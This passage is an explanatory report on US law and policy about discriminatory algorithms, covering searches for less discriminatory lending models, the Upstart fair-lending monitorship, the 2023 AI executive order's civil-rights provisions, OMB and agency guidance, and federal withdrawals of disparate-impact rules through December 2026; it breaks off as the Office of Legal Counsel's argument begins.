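In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested whether the gains hold on new data. They trained 10,000 versions of each model, repeatedly drew 100 of them, and chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data. They then compared its gap with the average gap of the 100 on a separate set. On the income data, the chosen model's gap was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average, depending on the type of model and how they varied it. Predictive performance improved for random forests and fell for logistic regression. On a small German credit dataset, where the gap was already small, the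 search produced no reliable reduction.

Testing on fresh data therefore answers the objection for a developer, but a court may have no fresh data, because by the time of a lawsuit the plaintiff may have seen both the lender's training data and its later decisions. Laufer and colleagues point out that a useless model can then look perfect. For example, a rule could approve exactly the people in the training data who repaid, and everyone in the later data. It would have perfect accuracy on the training data and no disparity on the later data. They conclude that past results alone cannot prove that an alternative exists, and that a court must ask whether the model would reasonably be expected to work on new applicants. A complicated model that beats a simple one on past data is especially suspect.

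Hindsight is a related problem. A lender may have two models that look identical during development and choose one arbitrarily. If the other turns out to have had less disparity among later applicants, a plaintiff could present it as the alternative the lender should have used. In the income experiment, one of the 99 rejected models was the fairest on new data between 27% and 70% of the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore caution against penalising a firm merely because it considered and rejected such a model. A rejected model, which Black and colleagues suggest might be evidence against a lender, is good evidence only if the lender could have known at the time that it was better.

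Laufer and colleagues also examined two reasons a firm might give for not finding an alternative. One is that an accurate model must produce a disparity. If half of group A and 30% of an equally large group B would repay, a perfectly accurate model has a 20-point gap in approval rates. Closing the gap would mean changing the decisions for at least 10% of applicants, so a model with no gap can be at most 90% accurate. A lender whose model is 80% accurate is below that limit, so an equally accurate set of decisions with no gap exists in principle, although the lender may be unable to train a model that makes them.

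The other reason is that the search is too hard. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. However, a firm with full information about the applicants can efficiently find a model that comes very close. The difficulty is a weak excuse if the law requires only a significantly better model.

### How lenders search in practice

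US lenders have long tested their models for discrimination. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists, but nobody from smaller institutions. Lenders searched for less discriminatory alternatives mainly because government examiners expected it; they worried less about private lawsuits.

Most interviewees described drop-one analysis, in which the lender removes one input, retrains the model, and repeats this for each input. This works poorly for complex models, because if two inputs carry the same information, removing either one changes little. A few lenders trained thousands of candidate models and chose the least discriminatory one within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Others accepted no loss of performance. One specialist asked why a lender would let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5%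 before retraining it, but refuse the same loss to reduce a disparity.

Many lenders keep data on applicants' race from the people who build their models because they fear disparate-treatment claims. One engineer described being told to change a model without being allowed to see the analysis that explained why. One lender gives its developers a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can use it because running it 150 times could amount to using the racial data itself.

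Developers can reduce the legal risk by using group data only to compare finished models. One engineer reported that their firm's lawyers accepted this. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) concludes that a more direct approach, adding race and gender to a risk model to correct its errors, would violate fair-lending law. Choosing among finished models is safer, but the legal dispute over race-aware design still applies to it.

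### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of a company's search for a less discriminatory algorithm concerns Upstart, whose software helps banks and investors decide on consumer loans. Its model used information about applicants' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund raised concerns that this could disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges. That December, Upstart and the two groups appointed Relman Colfax, a civil-rights law firm, as an independent monitor.

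Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of its four reports, describes a search for a less discriminatory algorithm. The monitor had found no evidence that individual inputs were acting as close proxies for race, but Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants' rate. The team then tried many combinations of inputs and adjusted the hyperparameters. It judged performance by Upstart's own error score, which combines mistakes about default with mistakes about early repayment, so lower scores are better.

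To set the tolerance, the monitor estimated how much the current model's average error would vary from one set of borrowers to another. That error had about a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the reported figure, so the monitor treated any alternative up to 10 points worse as comparable. The table shows two candidates. The profit figures assume that the current model's forecasts are exactly right, which the monitor knew was untrue.

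| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Effect on approval disparity for Black applicants | Smaller | Smaller still, with a ratio of at least 0.90 |
| Change in number of accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor considered Model 2 a likely viable alternative and would not have recommended Model 4. But Upstart had already updated its software, so the monitor recommended that the company apply the same method to future versions.

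Upstart rejected the tolerance and wanted to compare the two models directly on the same borrowers, which is the better way to detect a small difference. Suppose the current model's error is 100, 120 and 110 on three sets of borrowers, and the alternative's is 105, 125 and 115. Each model's error varies by 20 points across the sets, but the alternative's is always 5 points higher. The monitor replied that a consistent difference may still be too small to matter. In one test, an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on data from the development period was only 0.4 points worse on later loans. That test is weak support for the monitor's argument, because the monitor had used information from the later period to choose which inputs to remove.

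The monitor's tolerance also has a weakness, which is that it depends on how many sets of borrowers are tested. The monitor estimated that testing on 15 sets instead of 5 would narrow the range from 10 points to about 5, although investors' losses from a given error would be the same. A tolerance stated in money or defaults would avoid this. Model 2 would have passed either version of the monitor's test.

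The definition of a legitimate business purpose also matters. Model 2 identified defaulters just as well as the current model did, which suggests its extra error came mainly from predicting early repayment. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* states that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for lending disparities. If that is right, Upstart would have trouble defending its current model on the grounds that it better predicts early repayment. The monitor considered the question unsettled.

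Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search whenever a group's impact ratio falls below 0.90. Upstart also developed a search based on adversarial training but, because of its cost, planned to use it for disparate impact only when the ratio falls below 0.80. Upstart said its approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this. The monitor warned that a lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt an alternative. In its experience, less discriminatory models often perform somewhat worse on the lender's chosen measure, so the claim that equally good alternatives almost always exist may depend on how strictly a lender defines "equally good".

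### Is there a legal duty to search?

Under Title VII, the plaintiff must show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Black and colleagues argued in 2024 that the defendant should have to show, at the second step, that it made a reasonable search for one before using the model. They reasoned that a practice is hardly "necessary" if an equally good one with less disparity was available. Developers already have the data and train many versions to find the most accurate one, so comparing disparities as well adds little work. Plaintiffs usually lack the data, money and expertise to search. Under their proposal, a plaintiff could still win by finding an alternative that the defendant's reasonable search had missed.

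Employment law offers some precedent for expecting developers to search for less discriminatory alternatives. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that an employer had to show there was no acceptable alternative with less racial impact. In 1975 the Supreme Court said it was for the plaintiff to show that an alternative existed, but the federal guidelines of 1978 still expected employers to look for alternatives when validating a test. As late as 2006, an appeals court treated the absence of alternatives as part of the employer's defence.

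The text of Title VII is a serious obstacle to requiring defendants to search for alternatives, because the 1991 amendments expressly assign the third step, proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists, to the plaintiff. The housing department also put this burden on plaintiffs in its 2013 rule, partly to avoid making defendants prove that no alternative exists. Requiring defendants to show that they made a reasonable search would be less demanding, but it would still add to what Title VII says they must prove.

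The statutes also don't specify how good an alternative must be. Title VII refers to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before a Supreme Court ruling that Congress wanted to undo, but the law on that date was unclear. Some courts have since required an "equally effective" alternative, while the housing department rejected that phrase. *Lorillard* held that avoiding some extra administrative cost does not justify discrimination, but other courts have rejected alternatives because they cost too much.

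Black and colleagues hoped that federal agencies would use guidance and regulations to establish the duty to search. The CFPB had called rigorous searches a critical part of complying with fair-lending law, but in its 2026 rule it took the position that the credit statute does not cover disparate impact. Without a duty to search, a rejected applicant has to find the less discriminatory algorithm, and may need a court order to get the data to do so.

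## What did the 2023 executive order require on equity and civil rights?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development of AI, on 30 October 2023. Its civil-rights provisions required federal agencies to hold meetings, write reports, issue guidance and control discrimination in the AI systems they used. They did not require any private employer, lender or landlord to test a model. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, after agencies had delivered most of the documents.

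### From a white paper to an order

Much of the order's approach to discrimination comes from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a white paper with five principles for automated systems. One principle is protection from algorithmic discrimination, which the Blueprint defines as automated systems contributing to "unjustified different treatment or impacts" based on a list of protected traits. The word "impacts" covers disparate impact, and "unjustified" allows for the defence that a practice serves a real need.

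The white paper's technical advice is fairly sound. It asked developers to use data representative of the places where a system would run, compare several models, and choose the one with the least adverse impact. It also warned that developers who cannot observe what they want to predict may train on a poor substitute, as happened with the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness. The advice to find and remove proxies is less sound, because many weak proxies together can still reveal a person's group. As a fallback, it asked organisations to limit a proxy's weight and monitor the results.

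The Blueprint was not binding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy stated that it was not government policy and that its expectations went beyond existing law. The groups the office wanted developers to assess included rural people and people in persistent poverty, whom civil-rights statutes do not generally protect as such.

Four months later, the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14091* (2023), on racial equity, repeated the definition almost word for word. It added limited English proficiency and traits that people are only perceived to have. Federal agencies had to design, buy and use AI "in a manner that advances equity", as far as the law allowed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, welcomed this. Its *President Biden Signs Executive Order Advancing Racial Equity* (2023) describes the order as explicitly directing agencies to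 prevent and address algorithmic discrimination. The order's wording is a little weaker than that. Agencies had to use their civil-rights powers against discrimination in general, but they only had to "consider opportunities" to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination.

The Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) cited both earlier documents and turned their general aims into tasks for named officials.

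### Section 7, clause by clause

The order assigned more than 100 actions to over 50 federal entities, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report. Nine of the tasks listed in the report come from Section 7, "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights". Officials had to carry out the tasks worded with "shall" but could decline those they were only "encouraged" to do. Biden used "encouraged" mainly for regulators that Congress had made independent of the White House, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the order's definition of "agency" excludes.

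| Clause | Who | Task | Deadline | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1(a) | Attorney General | Coordinate enforcement of existing civil-rights laws on AI, and have the heads of federal civil-rights offices meet | 28 January 2024 for the meeting | Shall |
| 7.1(b) | Attorney General | Report to the president on AI in criminal justice | 29 October 2024 | Shall |
| 7.1(c) | Attorney General and a working group on policing | Recommend ways to recruit technical experts and train police; review the capacity to investigate rights violations involving AI | April to October 2024 | Shall |
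| 7.2(a) | All agencies | Use civil-rights offices to prevent unlawful discrimination by AI in federal programmes and benefits | None | Shall |
| 7.2(b)(i) | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Publish a plan on states' and localities' use of algorithms in benefits | 27 April 2024 | Shall |
| 7.2(b)(ii) | Department of Agriculture (USDA) | Issue guidance on the same subject for its own programmes | 27 April 2024 | Shall |
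| 7.3(a) | Labor Department | Publish guidance for federal contractors on hiring with AI | 29 October 2024 | Shall |
| 7.3(b) | CFPB and Federal Housing Finance Agency | Consider making regulated companies check underwriting and appraisal models for bias | None | Encouraged |
| 7.3(c) | Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | Issue guidance on tenant screening and on housing and credit advertising | 27 April 2024 | Shall (CFPB encouraged) |
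| 7.3(d) | Access Board, which sets accessibility standards | Consult the public and give advice on disability and biometric data | None | Encouraged |

The criminal-justice report had to cover sentencing, parole, bail, risk assessment, surveillance, prison management, forensic analysis and crime forecasting. Forecasting specifically included feeding historical crime data into software that predicts "hot spots". Researchers have used Oakland's drug arrests to simulate the feedback loops this practice can create.

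The order's clauses on public benefits are the most detailed about individuals. The Biden Administration wanted the HHS plan to promote notice to recipients that an algorithm was in use, regular checks for unjust denials, appeals to a human reviewer, and analysis of whether the systems achieved equitable outcomes. USDA's guidance had to identify when applicants could appeal to a person and make it possible to audit the logic behind an individual decision. Without such an audit, a reviewer hearing an appeal might be able to examine only the result.

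The order's language was weakest on private lending. Clause 7.3(b) is the only part of section 7 that raises the possibility of requiring private companies to test their models for disparities, and it only encouraged the two regulators to consider this, as they saw fit and where possible. The disability clause, which is similarly tentative, concerns unequal treatment from data such as gaze direction, eye tracking, gait and hand movements. These may differ in people with disabilities for reasons unrelated to what a system is meant to assess.

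### Health care and the government's own systems

Section 8 required HHS to set up an AI task force within 90 days and gave the task force another year to write a strategic plan. Among other topics, the plan was to cover equity in health AI, including the use of data broken down by affected group and "representative population data sets when developing new models". Developers and hospitals would also monitor existing models for bias. HHS published its plan on 10 January 2025, ten days before the order was revoked.

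Under the same section, HHS had to consider ways to help federally funded health providers understand how nondiscrimination laws applied to AI. It also had to create a programme to track clinical errors caused by AI, including errors that cause harm through bias.

Section 10.1(b) was the strongest provision, but it applied only to the federal government. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, 150 days to set minimum practices for federal uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. The Biden Administration listed practices drawn from a federal risk-management framework and from the Blueprint, which the White House had said in 2022 was not policy. These included checking data quality, reducing disparate impacts, notifying people, monitoring systems in use, and letting people take adverse decisions to a human. Agencies could be required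 to follow the Blueprint's advice in 2024.

### Training data or outcomes?

The order dealt far more with outcomes than with training data. Several of its discrimination provisions mentioned data, but only the health clause was plainly about the data that developers use to build models. The policing clause called for a report that would cover historical crime data. The tenant-screening clause concerned criminal, eviction and credit records, which a landlord may use to judge an applicant even if no model was trained on them. The disability clause concerned biometric data used as input to a system. The instruction to OMB mentioned assessing data quality only briefly.

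The order's emphasis on outcomes can reasonably be defended, because an agency can measure who gets benefits without access to a vendor's training data, and representative data does not guarantee a fair result. Following the health clause alone would not have revealed the hospital software's misleading label. But measuring outcomes shows only that something is wrong, and an agency also needs to know about the data and the label to choose a remedy. OMB supplied much of what the order left out.

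### OMB's rules for federal agencies

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, came out on 28 March 2024, the day it was due. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to make every "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" system meet the memo's minimum practices or stop using it. A system was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision affecting someone's rights. OMB exempted the intelligence agencies, and the order exempted national-security systems.

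Before using such a system, an agency had to document how the data was collected and prepared, where it came from, its quality and representativeness, and why it suited the task. It also had to explain how it or the vendor had dealt with gaps. If a vendor would not hand over the data, the agency had to get a description detailed enough to complete the record. In a footnote, OMB told agencies to check whether historical discrimination or poor representation in the data could lead to inequitable outcomes. In another, it said that the variable a model predicts should be reliably measurable and should adequately represent the real-world outcome the agency wants. That is the right test for a label, but OMB only recommended it, using "should", whereas it required the documentation, using "must".

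For rights-impacting systems, agencies also had to:

1. record any use of data about protected traits, and assess whether the model could foreseeably use other inputs as proxies for them;
2. test in real conditions for significant differences in the model's performance between demographic groups;
3. reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that decreased equity;
4. stop using the system for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

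The second step has a weakness because OMB's examples of performance, which were accuracy, precision and reliability in predicting outcomes, all depend on the label. The hospital score could have passed that test because it predicted cost about equally accurately for both races. To detect the bias, an agency would have needed to compare the health of patients of each race with the same score, or at least to take the footnote about labels seriously.

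Agencies had to notify people of adverse decisions, give them a way to contact the agency, and provide human review where practicable. People could also opt out of the AI in favour of a human decision-maker, except in fraud, cybersecurity and criminal investigations. An agency could waive the opt-out if it showed that the human alternative would be less fair, for example because it had a disparate impact.

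Mondaq's *The Impact of New Requirements and Guidance for AI Governance* (2024) notes that OMB's memo presumed many employment uses of AI to be rights-impacting but had no legal effect on the private sector. A federal agency using a résumé screener therefore had to follow the memo, while a retailer using the same product did not.

### Guidance for everyone else

On 4 April 2024 nine federal agencies issued the *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (Justice Department, 2024), expanding one that four of them had made a year earlier. It names data as a possible source of unlawful discrimination, citing datasets that are unrepresentative, "incorporate historical bias" or contain other errors, and systems that correlate data with protected classes. This covers three of the causes described earlier: missing groups, prejudiced records and proxies.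 It does not specifically mention the choice of a misleading label, though a general remark about flawed design assumptions may cover it.

The statement announced no new rules. The agencies held that existing laws applied to software as they did to any other practice. Their examples included a Justice Department court filing on tenant screening and a CFPB notice that lenders cannot use a model's complexity to excuse failing to explain a refusal. The Federal Trade Commission had gone furthest on training data by making companies destroy algorithms built with data they should not have collected. But the violation in those cases was improper collection, and a company can collect biased data lawfully. The Justice Department also recorded that it had held the meeting of civil-rights heads that section 7.1 required.

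HUD's two documents were the most substantial guidance for private companies. In the first, on tenant screening and dated 29 April 2024, HUD (2024) took the view that both the landlord and the screening company can be liable under the Fair Housing Act, even if the landlord makes the final decision. HUD said that a landlord remains responsible when the company recommends a denial, and that the company cannot avoid liability by adding a disclaimer. Two courts had accepted that screening companies could be liable in some circumstances, though one later found that the plaintiff had not proved that the company made housing unavailable.

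In its tenant-screening guidance, HUD recommended training models on demographically representative examples of both "good" and "bad" tenants, because a model may otherwise learn to reject some groups too often. It warned that real records reflect past and present discrimination, and suggested correcting for this with statistical adjustment or carefully built synthetic data. HUD also said that models should predict about equally well for each group, with similar error rates, and that companies should check whether many inputs together act as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

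HUD was most critical of credit scores. In August 2021 the median score was 727 for white people, 667 for Hispanic people, 627 for black people and 612 for Native Americans. More than half of white households had scores above 700, compared with 21% of black households. If applicants matched those figures, requiring a score above 700 would produce an impact ratio below 0.42. HUD knew of no study showing that credit scores accurately predict a successful tenancy. The scores estimate the risk of default on a loan, and generally omit rent paid on time. A landlord could reduce the disparity by ignoring the score when a housing voucher covers much of the rent, or by accepting people with no credit history.

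Errors in the records can also affect some groups more than others. Software that matches records by name alone is more likely to attach someone else's conviction or eviction to a person whose surname is common among Hispanic, Asian or black Americans. Matching on date of birth as well often fixes this problem, which changing the model's cut-off cannot do.

HUD released the screening guidance on 2 May together with a second document on online advertising. According to its announcement, HUD (2024) warned that platforms may break the law if their targeting or delivery tools keep housing advertisements from people because of a protected trait. Platforms may also break the law if these tools aim predatory products at vulnerable groups or charge different amounts to deliver advertisements based on a protected trait. Someone who never sees an advertisement doesn't apply, so the disparity would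 be missing from the landlord's records.

The Labor Department finished its guide for federal contractors on 29 April 2024, six months early. Its contractor-compliance office (OFCCP) warned in the announcement, *The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs Releases New Guidance*, that AI could "perpetuate unlawful bias". The main advice, as the law firm Ogletree summarises it, is that contractors should routinely check their tools for disparate impact, then reduce it or switch tools, and that they remain responsible when a vendor supplies the software. The guide was nonbinding, as K&L Gates' *OFCCP Guidance Expands Federal Scrutiny of Artificial Intelligence Use by Employers* (2024) points out, but contractors still had a legal duty not to discriminate.

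HHS and USDA published their benefits documents at the end of April 2024, and both followed the approach of OMB's memo. The documents were mostly advice, because states and localities run these programmes day to day and OMB had not required agencies to make its practices a condition of federal funding.

The Justice Department published *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* in December 2024, about a month late and seven weeks before President Biden left office. The report covered surveillance and identification, forensic analysis, predictive policing and risk assessment, and recommended safeguards such as testing and human oversight. Local police departments, which do most American policing, did not have to adopt any of these safeguards.

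### Parallel work at the EEOC and HHS

The EEOC issued technical assistance on Title VII in May 2023, before the order, and had issued a similar document on disability a year earlier. The Justice Department describes the 2023 document as explaining how hiring software may lead to disparate impact. The EEOC told employers that the four-fifths rule applied to software only as a rule of thumb, and that they could be liable for tools a vendor had designed. It also said an employer might be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm that it had considered during development. This was close to the evidence rule that Black and colleagues later suggested, but it did not require employers to search for less discriminatory algorithms.

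The other document was a legally binding regulation. HHS issued it in May 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule forbids covered providers and insurers to discriminate through tools that support decisions about patient care. From May 2025 they also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

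Checking a tool's inputs for protected traits is a practical first step because a hospital can often do it from the vendor's documentation, but it does not reliably locate bias. The cost-based score excluded race, and the check would have flagged it only because it used age and sex. The check would miss a tool that used none of the six traits, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

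### Too weak or an overreach?

Neither of Biden's orders gave a rejected applicant new grounds to sue, because a standard clause provided that the order did not "create any right or benefit" enforceable against the government "or any other person". If an agency failed to notify someone of an adverse decision, OMB could complain, but the person could not sue under the order. A tenant or job applicant had the same claims under the Fair Housing Act or Title VII as before. The orders changed how much attention federal officials paid to such cases, and the guidance gave companies a better idea of what those officials would look for.

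Civil-rights and technology groups mostly welcomed the programme but thought its safeguards too easy to avoid. Upturn (2023), a non-profit that studies technology and inequality, praised the commitment to testing in OMB's draft memo. It pointed out that tests had already revealed ways to reduce pronounced racial disparities in the tax authority's models for choosing whom to audit. But it objected that agencies had "significant leeway to waive compliance". Other groups shared the concern. *CDT's Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024), a joint list of requests from the Center for Democracy & Technology, covers exemptions from the minimum practices and the need for more detail on equity assessments.

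OMB kept the waivers in the final version. An agency's chief AI officer could set aside a requirement after finding, in writing, that it would increase overall risks or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to tell OMB within 30 days and generally publish a summary. This is better than an unrecorded exemption, but the officer was also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which gave them a reason to grant waivers generously.

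Republicans, by contrast, promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. The complaint about innovation has little to do with section 7, which did not regulate private models. Section 4 placed heavier demands on companies. Harris and Jaikaran explain that Biden used a defence-production law there to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and testing.

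The second charge has more support in the text. "Equity" in these documents covers more than nondiscrimination law does, and OMB required agencies to reduce even lawful disparities if they decreased equity. Opponents of disparate-impact liability could reasonably see this as pressure to adjust decisions until group outcomes converged. They could also object to the use of guidance, such as HUD's advice on credit scores. Landlords who read that advice had good reason to follow it because HUD investigates complaints, but HUD had not put it through the public comment process that a regulation normally needs. Supporters could answer that companies benefit from knowing how an enforcement agency reads the law, and that courts remained free to disagree.

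### What the revocation cancelled

Trump revoked Executive Orders 14110 and 14091 on his first day back in office. Revoking them ended the instruction to advance equity through AI and any continuing duties that rested on the orders alone. It could not undo tasks that agencies had finished, such as the civil-rights meeting and the criminal-justice report. It also did not change the civil-rights statutes or regulations such as the section 1557 rule, which HHS had issued under an act of Congress.

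Agency guidance also stayed in effect until the agency that issued it withdrew it, as many later did. Three days after the revocation, Trump ordered a review of everything done under Biden's AI order and told OMB to revise its memo, M-24-10. That memo stayed in force until April 2025, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memo still requires agencies to stop using an AI system if they cannot properly reduce its risks. Its stated aim on discrimination is to "mitigate any unlawful discrimination", while the old memo also covered harmful bias and loss of equity.

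## What has the federal government withdrawn since 2025, and on what argument?

Since April 2025 the Trump administration has withdrawn much of the federal regulation and guidance on disparate impact and told agencies to give the rest low priority. It makes the constitutional argument that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers and lenders to make decisions by race. It also argues that correcting an AI model for disparities makes its output less truthful. Congress has not changed the civil-rights statutes, so people can still sue under the ones that allow disparate-impact claims.

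### The order of April 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 April 2025. It sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order required agencies to give low priority to enforcing any statute or regulation that imposes such liability, including Title VII's disparate-impact provision. It gave the Attorney General and the EEOC's chair 45 days to review pending cases that relied on the doctrine, and all agencies 90 days to review consent judgments (settlements that a court enforces).

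Trump could do this without Congress because agencies choose which cases to pursue. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the EEOC would close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of the month, leaving the workers who had filed them to sue at their own expense.

The order says the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" wherever outcomes differ. Courts don't apply it that way, as the limits in the Supreme Court's 2015 housing ruling show. The order's claim that fear of lawsuits leads employers to drop useful tests is more plausible, though it gives no figures. Trump also told officials to advise employers on opening jobs to people without college degrees, yet disparate-impact claims have been used to challenge needless diploma requirements since Duke Power lost its case over one.

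### What each agency has repealed

| Date | Action | Kind of document | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14281 | Executive order | In force |
| 10 December 2025 | Justice Department repeals the disparate-impact parts of its Title VI rules | Regulation | In force |
| 14 January 2026 | HUD proposes to repeal its disparate-impact rule | Proposed regulation | Apparently still a proposal |
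| 22 April 2026 | CFPB removes the effects test from Regulation B | Regulation | In force since 21 July; under challenge in court |
| 9 June 2026 | Office of Legal Counsel issues its Title VII opinion | Legal opinion | Binds the EEOC, not the courts |
| June 2026 | Transportation Department repeals the disparate-impact parts of its Title VI rules | Regulation | Final |
| July 2026 | Federal personnel office drops the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules | Interim regulation | Issued |
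| 8 December 2026 | EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines | Guidance | Approved; planned to take effect in January 2027 |

The Title VI repeals probably matter most in practice, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce agencies' Title VI rules against unintended disparities. Someone harmed by such a disparity in a federally funded programme could therefore only complain to the agency, and these two departments no longer have a rule to apply. Agencies' Title VI rules need the president's approval. Trump's order withdrew the approvals that earlier presidents had given the Justice Department's provisions in 1966 and 1973, and the department then repealed those provisions.

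Housing is different because disparate-impact liability there rests on the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act. HUD (2026) proposes to remove a 2013 rule that recognised disparate-impact claims and set out who must prove what. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would then decide when a claim is viable without guidance from HUD's regulations. Judges no longer defer to such rules anyway, so tenants would lose a predictable procedure more than a right. HUD has already changed its enforcement priorities. In *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the National Apartment Association tells landlords that the department will put intentional discrimination first, and that in November 2025 it substantially changed its criminal-screening procedures for public housing authorities.

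Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026) calls the credit rule the most significant revision of Regulation B since Congress passed the credit law in 1974. Besides removing the effects test, the CFPB narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. It also changed the requirements that for-profit lenders must meet to run special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans designed for disadvantaged groups.

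On 27 May 2026, before the rule took effect, four plaintiffs sued in the federal district court in Washington. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they are the National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI. The last two are consultancies that test lenders' models for bias, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. "The statute did not change," said Lisa Rice, the president of the National Fair Housing Alliance. The alliance warns that the rule increases the risk from lenders' algorithms.

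The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts the statute, exceeds the CFPB's authority and skipped required procedures. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they also call it "independently invalid" because of how the Bureau's acting director was appointed. A judge could therefore restore the old regulation because of the appointment or a procedural fault, without deciding whether the credit law covers disparate impact. The CFPB could then issue the same rule again.

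### The EEOC's votes in December 2026

For anyone who audits hiring software, the biggest change is the loss of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC's proposal to withdraw them had gone to the White House for review, and the commission voted on 8 December. Four agencies had issued the guidelines jointly, so the EEOC could withdraw only its own version. The National Law Review quotes the EEOC's statement that rescission "would not impact other agencies' interpretation and application". OPM, the federal personnel office and one of the four agencies, had already removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations, citing the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion.

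The four-fifths calculation works as well as before, and TrustList points out that disparate-impact liability under Title VII remains. The larger loss may be the guidelines' advice on validation, which means collecting evidence that a selection method predicts good work. A validation study compares applicants' scores with their later performance, so it can reveal that a model has merely learned to imitate recruiters. Employers may still want a study to defend themselves in a private lawsuit, but the main federal enforcer no longer asks for one.

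The same day, the commission ended a 1966 requirement that larger employers report the race and sex of their workers each year. It covered employers with at least 100 workers and federal contractors with at least 50, according to WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026), an Associated Press story. Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, argued that companies that expect scrutiny of their disparities have an incentive to "manage those numbers" by hiring to quotas. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, replied that "erasing data won't erase discrimination". She cited a waste company that the EEOC had accused of rejecting qualified women as lorry drivers. Its workforce reports showed one woman among roughly 50 workers over four years.

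These reports count employees, not applicants, so they could not show how a résumé screener treated applicants, but investigators used them to decide where to look. Karla Gilbride, the EEOC's general counsel under Biden, said in NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) that enforcement would become "more difficult, more time consuming, more laborious and less efficient". The EEOC can still subpoena the data during an investigation, as Lucas says, but that helps only after somebody has complained, and rejected applicants rarely know how the software treated everyone else. Some states, including California and Illinois, still require similar reports.

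### What happened to the guidance on AI

Agencies withdrew most of their guidance on AI and discrimination within about eight months of Trump's return to office. In January 2025 the EEOC removed its papers on hiring software, including the 2023 document on Title VII. The Labor Department withdrew its guide for federal contractors at about the same time. Trump had just revoked the 1965 executive order that imposed many of the duties the guide explained.

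In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its notice that lenders cannot use a model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining why they refused credit. The credit law itself still requires lenders to give reasons. That September, HUD withdrew its papers on tenant screening and online advertising. According to the National Apartment Association, HUD said it was revoking guidance because the documents did not fit the text of the Fair Housing Act.

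The federal government has since withdrawn documents that affect AI but don't mention it. In October 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which many employers check with automated background-screening services.

OMB's April 2025 memorandum on the government's own AI systems kept more of the earlier requirements. It merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies a year to comply. Agencies must still test these systems before use, assess the quality of the data, monitor the systems afterwards and offer people a human review of adverse decisions where appropriate. But the memo dropped the duties to look for proxies and to compare a model's performance across demographic groups. An agency that skips the comparison may not discover the unlawful discrimination it is still required to reduce.

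### The equal-protection argument

Lucas asked the Office of Legal Counsel in February 2026 whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. The office answered that they were not. Its reasoning starts from a point that few lawyers dispute, that the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate intentionally by race but does not forbid neutral laws with unequal effects. The Office of Legal Counsel then argues as follows:

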